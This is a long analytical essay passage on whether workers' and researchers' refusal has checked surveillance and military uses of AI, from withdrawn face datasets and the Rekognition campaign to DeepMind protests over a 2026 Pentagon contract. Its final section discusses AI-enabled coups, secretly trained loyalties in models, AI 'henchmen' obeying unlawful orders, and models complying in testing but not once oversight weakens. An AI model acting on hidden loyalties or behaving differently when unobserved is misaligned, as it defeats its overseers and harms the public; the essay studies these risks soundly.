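The papers might matter more for DNA, because they contain reference data that is laborious to collect, but the retractions came too late. Undark's *Science and Surveillance* (2019) noted that China's police ministry had already used a Yale researcher's data to develop tests for distinguishing Uyghurs. In December 2021, when the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a paper based on DNA samples from across China, other researchers had already reused its findings and almost 40,000 profiles were still searchable online,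 according to The Intercept (2021).

Testing equipment is harder to copy than a paper, so a seller might have more leverage than a journal. The American company Thermo Fisher stopped selling its DNA identification products in Xinjiang in 2019 and in Tibet in mid-2023, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). But in 2021 the New York Times found Chinese brokers still selling the company's equipment in Xinjiang, as The Intercept (2022) noted in a report on a similar sale in Tibet. The police may have paid more or waited longer, but they could still buy the kits.

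Moreau's one clear success against a surveillance programme came before the campaign over China and involved no boycott. In 2015 Kuwait passed a law requiring DNA profiles of its whole population and of visitors, and Moreau persuaded the European Society of Human Genetics to speak out. International criticism helped, but Kuwait's constitutional court struck the law down in 2017 after a Kuwaiti lawyer challenged it, an option Uyghurs did not have.

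Academics have also tried to stop a paper before publication. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software, developed in part by a former New York police officer, that it said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal, with 80% accuracy and no racial bias. More than 2,000 researchers signed a letter asking Springer Nature not to publish a paper on the software and asking all publishers to refuse similar work. They argued that data on arrests and convictions record how police and courts behave, so a program trained on them would learn whom the justice system punishes.

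Springer Nature replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review. The letter probably made other journals warier of the subject, but there is no sign that any police force had been waiting for the software. If one had been, the university could have given it the software without publishing the paper.

### Withdrawn face datasets

Datasets look like a better thing to withhold, because a face-recognition program needs many photographs. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million pictures from the web of 100,000 people. Researchers used DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people walking around Duke University in North Carolina, to teach software to follow a person from one camera to the next. In 2019 Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who investigate such datasets, drew attention to how the creators had collected the images and who was using them. The creators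 took both datasets down.

To find out what happened next, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it, and searched for remaining copies (*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, 2021).

| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public download sites | No copies found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
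| Collections of trained models still online | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Since the sample covered a fifth of the papers, the full totals for 2020 were probably around 270 and 365. Many researchers used derived versions, which the original creators did not control. For instance, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M for a face-recognition contest in 2019, along with models trained on it. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used this version in its experiments. A company that downloads one of the trained models gets most of the benefit of the photographs without having them.

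Withdrawing a dataset can also work by making clear that people shouldn't use it, but Microsoft didn't do this. It told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through an official channel.

The licences did little to restrict use. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 collections of models that Peng and colleagues found came with licences permitting commercial use. DukeMTMC's licence also ruled out commercial purposes, but Peng and colleagues point out that government use isn't commercial, so a police force could perhaps have used the data without breaking the terms.

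Use of MS-Celeb-1M does seem to have fallen eventually. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, found only four software projects that used it, compared with the earlier 21. The two searches may not have been equally thorough. Researchers also had a better dataset by then, WebFace260M, which a team that included Tsinghua University in Beijing had released in 2021 with 260 million images of four million people.

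All this evidence concerns published research, so it can't show whether any police system lost accuracy. Such a loss would be surprising, because the people who obeyed the withdrawals were mostly academics, and the governments with the most ambitious surveillance programmes have passport and identity-card photographs of their entire populations.

### Sponsors, recruits and mathematicians

ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, manages investigations with software from Palantir. In June 2019 the Privacy Law Scholars Conference dropped Palantir as a sponsor over this work. The Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing, did the same in August. ICE renewed its contract with Palantir that month, for about $50 million over three years.

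Sponsorship gives a company goodwill and a chance to meet students, which it can do in other ways. A boycott by students should hurt more. In autumn 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 universities pledged not to work for Palantir while it served ICE. Palantir may have lost some good engineers as a result, but its revenue grew about sixfold between 2019 and 2025. In April 2025 ICE awarded it $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking their departure. That year Palantir started a fellowship for school leavers who skip university. It accepted 22 of the more than 500 people who applied for the first round, so even a complete ban from campuses wouldn't have cut off its supply of recruits.

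In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a group of mathematicians wrote to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* urging colleagues to stop working with police departments. More than 1,400 researchers signed the letter within days. They singled out predictive policing and the company PredPol, which mathematicians had helped to found.

The mathematicians' boycott in 2020 came too late to deprive PredPol of the mathematics it used. Its method treats crimes like earthquakes, each of which makes another one nearby more likely for a while, and its inventors had published the equations in 2011. By 2020, the company needed programmers and salespeople more than professors. Some of its customers were already leaving. Los Angeles had announced in April that it would stop using PredPol, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, the company's home town, banned predictive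 policing a week after the mathematicians wrote their letter, but its police chief had already suspended the software in 2017.

The letter did lead mathematicians to argue openly about working with police, and some may have turned down projects because of it. The signatories also asked for public audits of any algorithm with serious effects on people's lives, a fallback that most of the boycotts here lacked. Police can't easily get the outside experts an audit needs if all the experts refuse to work with them.

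### Amazon's Rekognition

The academic campaign that came closest to changing what police used began with an audit. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published tests of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Amazon's Rekognition made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that police used a different feature, which compares a face with those in a database. In April a group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, published a letter defending the tests and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. More than 70 researchers eventually signed it.

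None of the signatories could withhold anything Rekognition needed. Most didn't work for Amazon, and the product was already on sale. They lent their expertise to a campaign by civil liberties groups, which shareholders and some Amazon employees had joined. Amazon kept selling Rekognition for another 14 months. At its annual meeting in May 2019, a proposal to restrict sales to governments won 2.4% of the vote.

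On 10 June 2020, two weeks after George Floyd's murder, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching, saying this might give Congress time to pass rules. IBM had said two days earlier that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law. Given the timing, the protests over Floyd's death were almost certainly the immediate cause. But without the researchers' tests, companies looking for a response to protests about racism might not have thought of facial recognition.

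The moratorium affected at least one deployment. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using Rekognition, which it had used since 2017 to compare suspects' faces with its jail photographs. If the office never bought a substitute, then a company's refusal stopped a deployment for one user, and academics would deserve some of the credit, though less than the demonstrators.

For American police as a whole, the outcome was "replaced" at most, because Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had never been their main suppliers of facial recognition. Police mostly bought it from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which kept selling it. Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission, also kept selling to police. It claimed more than 600 law enforcement customers in January 2020 and 3,100 two years later. The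 researchers could criticise Rekognition because Amazon let them test it, and Clearview gave outsiders much less to examine.

Congress didn't pass the rules Amazon had said it was waiting for, and in May 2021 the company extended its moratorium indefinitely. IBM returned to the field in 2023 with a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government that would include face matching. In January 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. It wasn't clear from the entry whether the FBI would also use it to identify people.

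Clearview and Axon have supplied face recognition to law enforcement without needing Amazon's software. ICE bought $3.75 million worth of Clearview's services in September 2025, and police in Edmonton began testing Axon's face-matching body cameras three months later.

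## Whether AI workers still have the leverage they had in 2018

Employees of an AI company can withhold work their employer depends on, whereas university researchers had little to withhold from police forces that already owned their systems. In 2019 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told an interviewer that AI researchers were scarce, so "researchers individually have a lot of power", and that the best thing they could do was avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. In 2026 Google signed a classified Pentagon contract even though some DeepMind staff had tried to prevent it.

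### Where leverage comes from

In a 2020 study, Belfield tried to explain what activism by AI workers and academics had achieved over the previous six years. Borrowing from labour economics, he defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side in a disagreement while withstanding one's own. An engineer who can find an equally good job within a week loses little by quitting, but a company that needs six months to replace her may lose a lot.

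He also thought a shared culture helped AI researchers act together, since they attended the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and broadly agreed about their responsibilities. He thought four of the five factors he took from the labour literature favoured the workers, all except the structure of bargaining. He expected most of their advantages to last, but left open whether the supply of trained people would catch up with demand and whether a larger workforce would stay united.

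| Factor | Belfield's forecast in 2020 | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Services need constant upkeep and consumers can desert them, with little change ahead | Still true of chatbots, as OpenAI found when customers boycotted ChatGPT |
| Structure of bargaining | Employers keep the upper hand because few workers have unions and many sign secrecy agreements | Mostly right, though some DeepMind staff want a union and Google has relaxed a gagging clause |
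| Technology of production | Skilled staff stay hard to replace, perhaps slightly less so | Probably true of top researchers, but less clearly of other engineers as AI writes more of the code |
| Supply and demand | Supply grows, but demand may grow as fast | Companies lay off some engineers and pay enormous sums for others |
| Commitment to acting together | Uncertain | Far fewer signatures at Google than in 2018 |

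Belfield's forecast mostly treated "AI talent" as one group, but its members' bargaining power has since diverged. A software engineer worried about layoffs and a scientist whom three companies want to hire may both work on Gemini, but only the scientist can threaten to leave at little personal risk.

In an appendix, Belfield wrote that employees, managers and the government would all have to agree before leading AI companies worked widely on autonomous weapons. The 2026 contracts count against that idea, because managers and officials agreed on very permissive terms for military use without the consent of the staff who objected. The contracts aren't agreements to build such weapons, however. Belfield's analysis also doesn't account for a government that punishes a company for refusing.

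### What researchers said they would do

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers how they would respond if their own organisation took on military work. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Each respondent considered two of three kinds of work: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and military logistics.

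Lethal autonomous weapons drew the most opposition, with 58% of respondents strongly opposed to other researchers working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Among all who opposed work on autonomous weapons, strongly or not, 75% said they would avoid it themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Across all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out publicly. Respondents supported Google's exit from Maven by 59% to 9%.

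These answers probably overstate how many people would leave. The survey grouped resigning and threatening to resign as one response, although threatening is a much smaller sacrifice. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities, so many of them were imagining a situation they were unlikely to face. A contract for a general-purpose model is also less clear-cut than an order to build a lethal autonomous weapon, because an employee can reasonably expect the Pentagon to use Gemini mostly for logistics and paperwork, which few respondents minded.

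Even so, far fewer employees acted than researchers' statements would suggest. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, nearly 200 signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind in 2024, which implies a staff of about 4,000. If 31% of them had resigned or threatened to, that would have been more than 1,200 people. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who left over the Pentagon contract, wrote in July 2026 that he knew of only one other person who had done the same. A third person resigned in October. Others may have threatened privately to resign or left quietly, but nothing suggests that hundreds did.

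In 2018, about a dozen employees quit over Maven and more than 4,000 signed the letter, a ratio of roughly 0.3%. The ratio was the same in 2026, with three known resignations and about a thousand signatures. The numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that protesters in 2018 were no more willing to quit than those in 2026. The 2018 protest was larger, however, and management gave way.

### The campaign at Google

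Turner started his campaign in early 2026 because Google was selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. He widened it when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he didn't expect the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers to change Google's mind. He thought losing a few people who were very hard to replace could, and that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

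In late February Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two limits. They did this in a day or two, and most or all of the signers were from DeepMind. In March Dean joined researchers from Google and OpenAI in signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuits, going further than any other Google executive.

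That brief may have affected the Pentagon more than it affected Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests. A former official said that the signatures had added to these concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google might "bow out again". This is some of the best evidence that staff protest can matter to a military buyer, because it comes from the buyer's side and shows that Maven still had an effect eight years later. But the Pentagon could be wary of Google because it already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, and it still signed with Google about six weeks later.

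Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits that Google could offer the Pentagon. It would have required human control over each use of force and ruled out using AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A review body of senior staff, answering to the chief scientist, would have advised on contracts. Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March, and in April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an evaluation. He infers from the final contract, which has no binding limits, that Dean never threatened to leave. But he doesn't reveal what Dean told him, and a failed threat could have led to the same contract.

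In late April more than 600 employees signed an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They argued that the only way to keep Google clear of harmful uses was to "reject any classified workloads", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set. The contract became public almost immediately afterwards.

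An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. Google's workforce has roughly doubled since 2018, so that was about 0.5% of staff, compared with about 5% for the Maven letter. Opposition was more common inside DeepMind. If nearly all of Turner's 250 signatures came from there, they would represent about 6% of its 2024 staff. Management replied with a memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, complained that the company had encouraged staff to trust its leaders but that "it's all left very broad".

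### The people who resigned

The other departure Turner knew of was René Mayrhofer's. Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android software, announced in June that he was leaving and said management had lost its moral compass. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that he called the decision "unavoidable".

Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and followed the war in Gaza while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. The day after the Pentagon contract became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a "personal sick-out".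 She formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle writes that she objected to what her employer was already doing, unlike a wave of researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

There is no public evidence that Turner, Mayrhofer or Liguori worked on the Pentagon contract. Liguori's project was about as unrelated to warfare as any at DeepMind. The three could embarrass Google and make recruitment a little harder, but their absence would not have delayed the military's use of Gemini.

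Liguori did help win one concession. Google employees had signed a lifetime promise not to disparage the company, and she broke it by speaking to reporters. DeepMind staff then challenged the clause, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early November an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. The concession was minor for Google and did not affect its customer contracts. But Liguori told Breese that she had always been ready to be fired, and that "being sued by Google is different". Without that risk, more people may speak out when they leave.

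### The union drive at DeepMind

Other DeepMind staff in London tried to make objecting less risky for individuals. In early May they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 employees. It would be the first union at a leading AI developer, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The CWU said that 98% of its DeepMind members who voted had backed the bid, but did not say how many voted. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted.

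The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promise about weapons and surveillance that it dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The individual right would probably be the easiest for Google to grant, and would do the least to stop a deployment. It would protect people who now depend on a sympathetic manager. But it could also leave military projects to people who approve of them, as the informal transfers after Maven could.

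Recognition would not necessarily let staff negotiate over the Pentagon contract either. A British union that wins recognition through the legal process gains the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and the employer can decline to discuss anything else. The organisers' more powerful idea was a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving core products such as Gemini. Unlike the three resignations, a strike could affect a product the military uses, though the version already on its networks would keep running. The strike would also hurt Google's business with other customers, which is likely to worry executives more.

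### Why OpenAI's staff got more

Protests by OpenAI's staff and customers had quickly led the company to amend its surveillance terms, though the new wording may do little to restrain the Pentagon. Google's staff didn't get even a change in wording.

Public attention explains the difference better than layoffs and automation, which affected both companies. OpenAI signed on the day the government banned Anthropic, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and customers could punish it by deleting an app. Google signed two months later, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan suspected that the company was hoping people had "moved on". This fits Belfield's argument that workers gain power when their employer sells to the public, because they can recruit its customers. It also means OpenAI's staff may deserve only part of the credit, since nobody outside the company knows whether the employees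 or the cancelled subscriptions worried its executives more.

### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The government has made it much riskier for managers to agree with their staff. In 2018 Google risked losing one contract and future military business by leaving Maven. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Turner believes that fear of the Trump administration explains part of the silence among senior people, and he points to Google's large government business and its exposure in competition cases. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that similar fear had led the company to give up its promise on weapons, though he said he had no inside information. But Google may have acted the same way without that fear, since it had been courting the Pentagon for years and its memo to staff suggests it wanted the work.

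The agreements rivals had already signed matter less than they first appear to, because Amazon and Microsoft were also eager to sell to the military in 2018, and Google still left Maven. The agreements did give Google's managers a ready answer to critics, since OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and so had Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon by early May.

Organising has also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The low number of signatures fits her account, as does the DeepMind researcher's report that some colleagues had never heard of the letter. Turner got round the problem by posting in a discussion channel and privately contacting people who reacted with a heart, which more than 125 did. Liguori said when she posted news articles about Nimbus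 containing the word "genocide", Google deleted the links for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

Employees have also seen what can happen to colleagues who speak out. Google fired about 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins over Nimbus. Earlier, it had forced out Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and in January 2021 it locked her colleague and defender Margaret Mitchell out of its network. Google said its systems did this automatically after her account shared thousands of files with outsiders, according to Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). Neither woman's case concerned military work, but both may still have discouraged employees from protesting.

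Laura Nolan and the DeepMind researcher both thought that layoffs and automation had weakened staff. Layoffs make it riskier to give up a job. Automation could matter more in the long run, because a company whose AI writes much of its code can lose more engineers before its work slows down, which would make a strike less effective. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. No executive is on record as ignoring a petition because software could do the signatories' jobs.

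The shift to general-purpose models will probably outlast the other changes, several of which a better job market or a friendlier government could undo. An engineer on Maven knew that the software was for drone footage and could ask for another task. Someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both students and targeting staff, and can't refuse the military part without refusing the whole job. That person also can't see what users do with the model on a classified network. The DeepMind researcher worried that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

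### The leverage of the highest-paid researchers

The pay of top researchers suggests that some individuals have more leverage than ever. In 2018 the New York Times reported that AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which Belfield took as a sign of their bargaining power. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. Companies are unlikely to offer anywhere near that much to people they could easily replace. Turner writes that people who leave one top AI company often get a huge bonus for joining another, and that OpenAI's safety team approached him after he left Google.

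High pay can also discourage employees from leaving, since part of it usually comes as shares that they lose if they leave early. Turner thought a joint threat to leave was fragile because Google could offer a few of the most senior people $15 million each to stay, and the rest would lose confidence in one another. Suppose five researchers agree to leave together, each has an 80% chance of following through, and the threat works only if all five do. If their decisions are independent, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice, one defection makes the next more likely. If one person's departure would hurt Google enough, the chance of success is 80%, which is why Turner concentrated on Dean.

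These percentages are invented, and a company might well give in if only three of its five stars held firm. But the example shows how people can have leverage without using it. In 2018, that leverage was spread across thousands of employees who could together embarrass Google. A few dozen people now seem to hold more of it, and many of them have friends at the company they would have to threaten, own shares in it, and have put years of work into it.

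### What would show that leverage remains

A longer list of signatures would reveal little, since Google has shown that it can ignore a thousand. These events would be better evidence:

- **A strike with a measurable cost.** DeepMind staff stop work on Gemini, a release slips, and Google then changes its terms with the Pentagon.
- **A public ultimatum from someone senior.** A researcher of Dean's standing makes staying conditional on a binding limit, and the limit appears in the contract.
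- **A concession made before a scandal.** A company narrows a military contract because its staff object, without a newspaper investigation or a customer boycott to push it.
- **Precautions by the buyer.** The Pentagon starts asking AI companies to promise that they won't withdraw, as Israel did with Nimbus, and officials give staff protests as the reason.

Google already has an internal process that can turn down military work. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, an ethics review led the company to leave the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February, although it officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". If records of that review showed that managers feared resignations, that would mean staff still had some influence over individual projects even after losing the argument about the main contract.

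## Whether refusal could check the misuse of more advanced AI

If AI companies come to need fewer people, even a scientist of Jeff Dean's standing will eventually have little leverage from refusing to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could also replace the soldiers and civil servants who might otherwise refuse to help with a coup, which could let a very small group seize control of a country.

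### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Anyone trying to seize power illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the ministries running afterwards. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. A leader whose AI systems could do all this work, and did it on command, would no longer face that check.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into models that the government then buys. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In the second and third cases, AI executives could be plotters, as presidents and generals are in ordinary coups. Davidson explains the reasoning at length in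 *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

Some good evidence supports the historical premise. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

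But refusal has also failed. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities dismissed him, and a court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his troops into the city, where the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more. Similarly, after Google left Maven, others took over its work.

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. If he is right, plotters need only fairly few active helpers, provided everyone else thinks the outcome is settled. The check that AI would remove is then weaker than the argument suggests. It also depends on people knowing that others will refuse, as Kapp's opponents did when they could see that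 the whole city had stopped.

### How much of the work AI could do

AI is already replacing some of the people who could object to a military target. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had employed more than 2,000.

Surveillance is probably the easiest part to automate. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of 16 million, partly because people had to listen to the recordings and read the letters. Software can now transcribe and search calls on the scale at which Unit 8200 recorded them.

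A coup in the near future would still need soldiers to take physical control, because no army is known to have robots that could hold a capital city, and drones that can destroy a tank can't search a parliament or guard prisoners. The plotters might need fewer soldiers, though, and might have better information about which ones were likely to disobey. The argument is therefore more convincing for a government that already holds power and wants to keep it than for a group that has to take it by force.

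The remaining premise is that AI systems would obey. Today's models often decline requests because developers trained them to, but a developer can train them differently. Whether an AI workforce would be more obedient than a human one therefore depends on how developers choose to train it.

### Whether a few insiders would matter more

The fewer people a plan to misuse AI needs, the less likely it is that any of them will object. If the plan needs n people who decide independently, each with a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This could offset any extra influence that people inside AI companies have because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models.

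| People the plan needs | Chance that at least one objects | One objector's share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

The 1% figure is invented, and it is too high for a small group, because plotters would pick people they trusted. An objector in a group of 2,000 is easy to replace but can still warn a journalist or a judge, which may ruin a plan that depends on secrecy. An objector can do much more damage by leaving a group of 20, but a group that small probably won't have one. Each insider in a small group would therefore matter more, but outsiders would have less reason to rely on insiders to refuse.

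The timing of a refusal also matters, because a finished model is a file that a few operators can run if they have the computers. Researchers have most of their leverage before they hand the model over, and they lose more of it as AI takes over research. Those who plan to refuse only when the danger is obvious may by then have no work left to withhold.

A developer has the most power over a military when it is the only supplier, whether it is conscientious or unscrupulous. The Pentagon's switch from one classified model to several made it much easier to replace any company that refuses. The switch also made it harder for one company to put a hidden loyalty into everything the military uses, and Davidson and his co-authors want more than one group to have access to the strongest systems for similar reasons.

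### What people need in order to refuse

To refuse, researchers have to know what their work is for. The military's AI agreements are so secret that journalists had to go to court for the records, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI published only "snippets" of its classified agreement, so nobody outside could check what the company said about its limits. A hidden loyalty in a model would be worse still, because most of the engineers improving the model wouldn't know about it and could find it only by testing for it.

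For refusal to work, the employer also has to need the people who refuse, or at least worry about losing them. OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its staff would accept military use on "all lawful uses" terms before agreeing to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). Concern about staff objections may therefore have delayed the agreement, an effect that wouldn't appear in a list of petitions or resignations. This probably didn't delay the service itself, though, because the Pentagon then took more than six months to add ChatGPT to the platform.

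Refusal is more effective if people at rival companies act together, because a rival is the most likely replacement for a company that refuses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. None of the letters about military work described so far had signatories from so many competing companies. But the signatories of this letter did not promise to stop work if they failed to get the tools.

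### Legal compulsion and whistleblower protection

A government may be able to override a company's refusal. The Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies accept orders that are necessary for national defence and fill them before others. The government never used the act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether it can force a developer to remove a model's limits.

The Commerce Department's regulations under the act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, and that a Claude without them was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison,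 so the personal risk to executives would have been greater than the financial risk to the company.

The act leaves engineers free to resign, but China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Even in the United States, resignations would achieve little once the government had a working copy of the model on its own computers.

Employees who would rather report misuse than leave have patchy protection. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would bar employers from firing people for warning Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about dangerous AI, and those who suffered retaliation could be reinstated with double their lost pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure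 agreements discourage disclosures, and 22 groups have backed the bill (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It was still in committee in June 2026.

Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the EU's AI Act was written with military misuse in mind. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Breaches of the EU's AI Act come under the bloc's whistleblower rules from August 2026, but the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

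An older US statute may be more useful. It protects employees of defence contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about illegality or abuse of authority connected with a Pentagon contract. An engineer who learned that the military was using a model illegally could rely on it, provided they disclosed classified information only to people cleared to receive it. It wouldn't help someone who objected to a lawful use, which is what most objectors since 2018 have done.

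Another gap is that the California law and the Senate bill protect reports to officials and managers, but not to private safety groups. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

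### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused, developers could build the systems to refuse instead. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI* for AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. They think developers should design agents to obey the law even when the people instructing them want otherwise. They contrast these agents with what they call AI henchmen, which do whatever their owners ask.

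Suppose a presidential aide tells an AI agent at the tax authority to audit the party's leading opponents. US law forbids White House staff to request such audits. A human official could refuse, and might worry about going to prison. An agent that simply followed instructions would begin at once, and the aide would need no accomplice at the agency. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (*AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, 2025) say the government should verify that agents would follow the law and decline such a request before giving them any official power.

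The law places duties on people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that "AIs should follow the law" is at present a bit like saying that cows should. He proposes that legislatures give agents legal duties without rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for something similar, including Spanish entities that have no legal personality. She worries more about the technical problem that a model may comply during testing and stop when oversight weakens.

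The proposal also covers less than it seems to. Congress hasn't banned compiling profiles of Americans from purchased data, the use that worried Amodei most, so an agent that obeyed the law perfectly would still do it. The agent wouldn't hinder a leader who changed the law first, and it may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal. A request to find everyone who was near a building on a certain night could come from a murder investigation or from someone hunting protesters.

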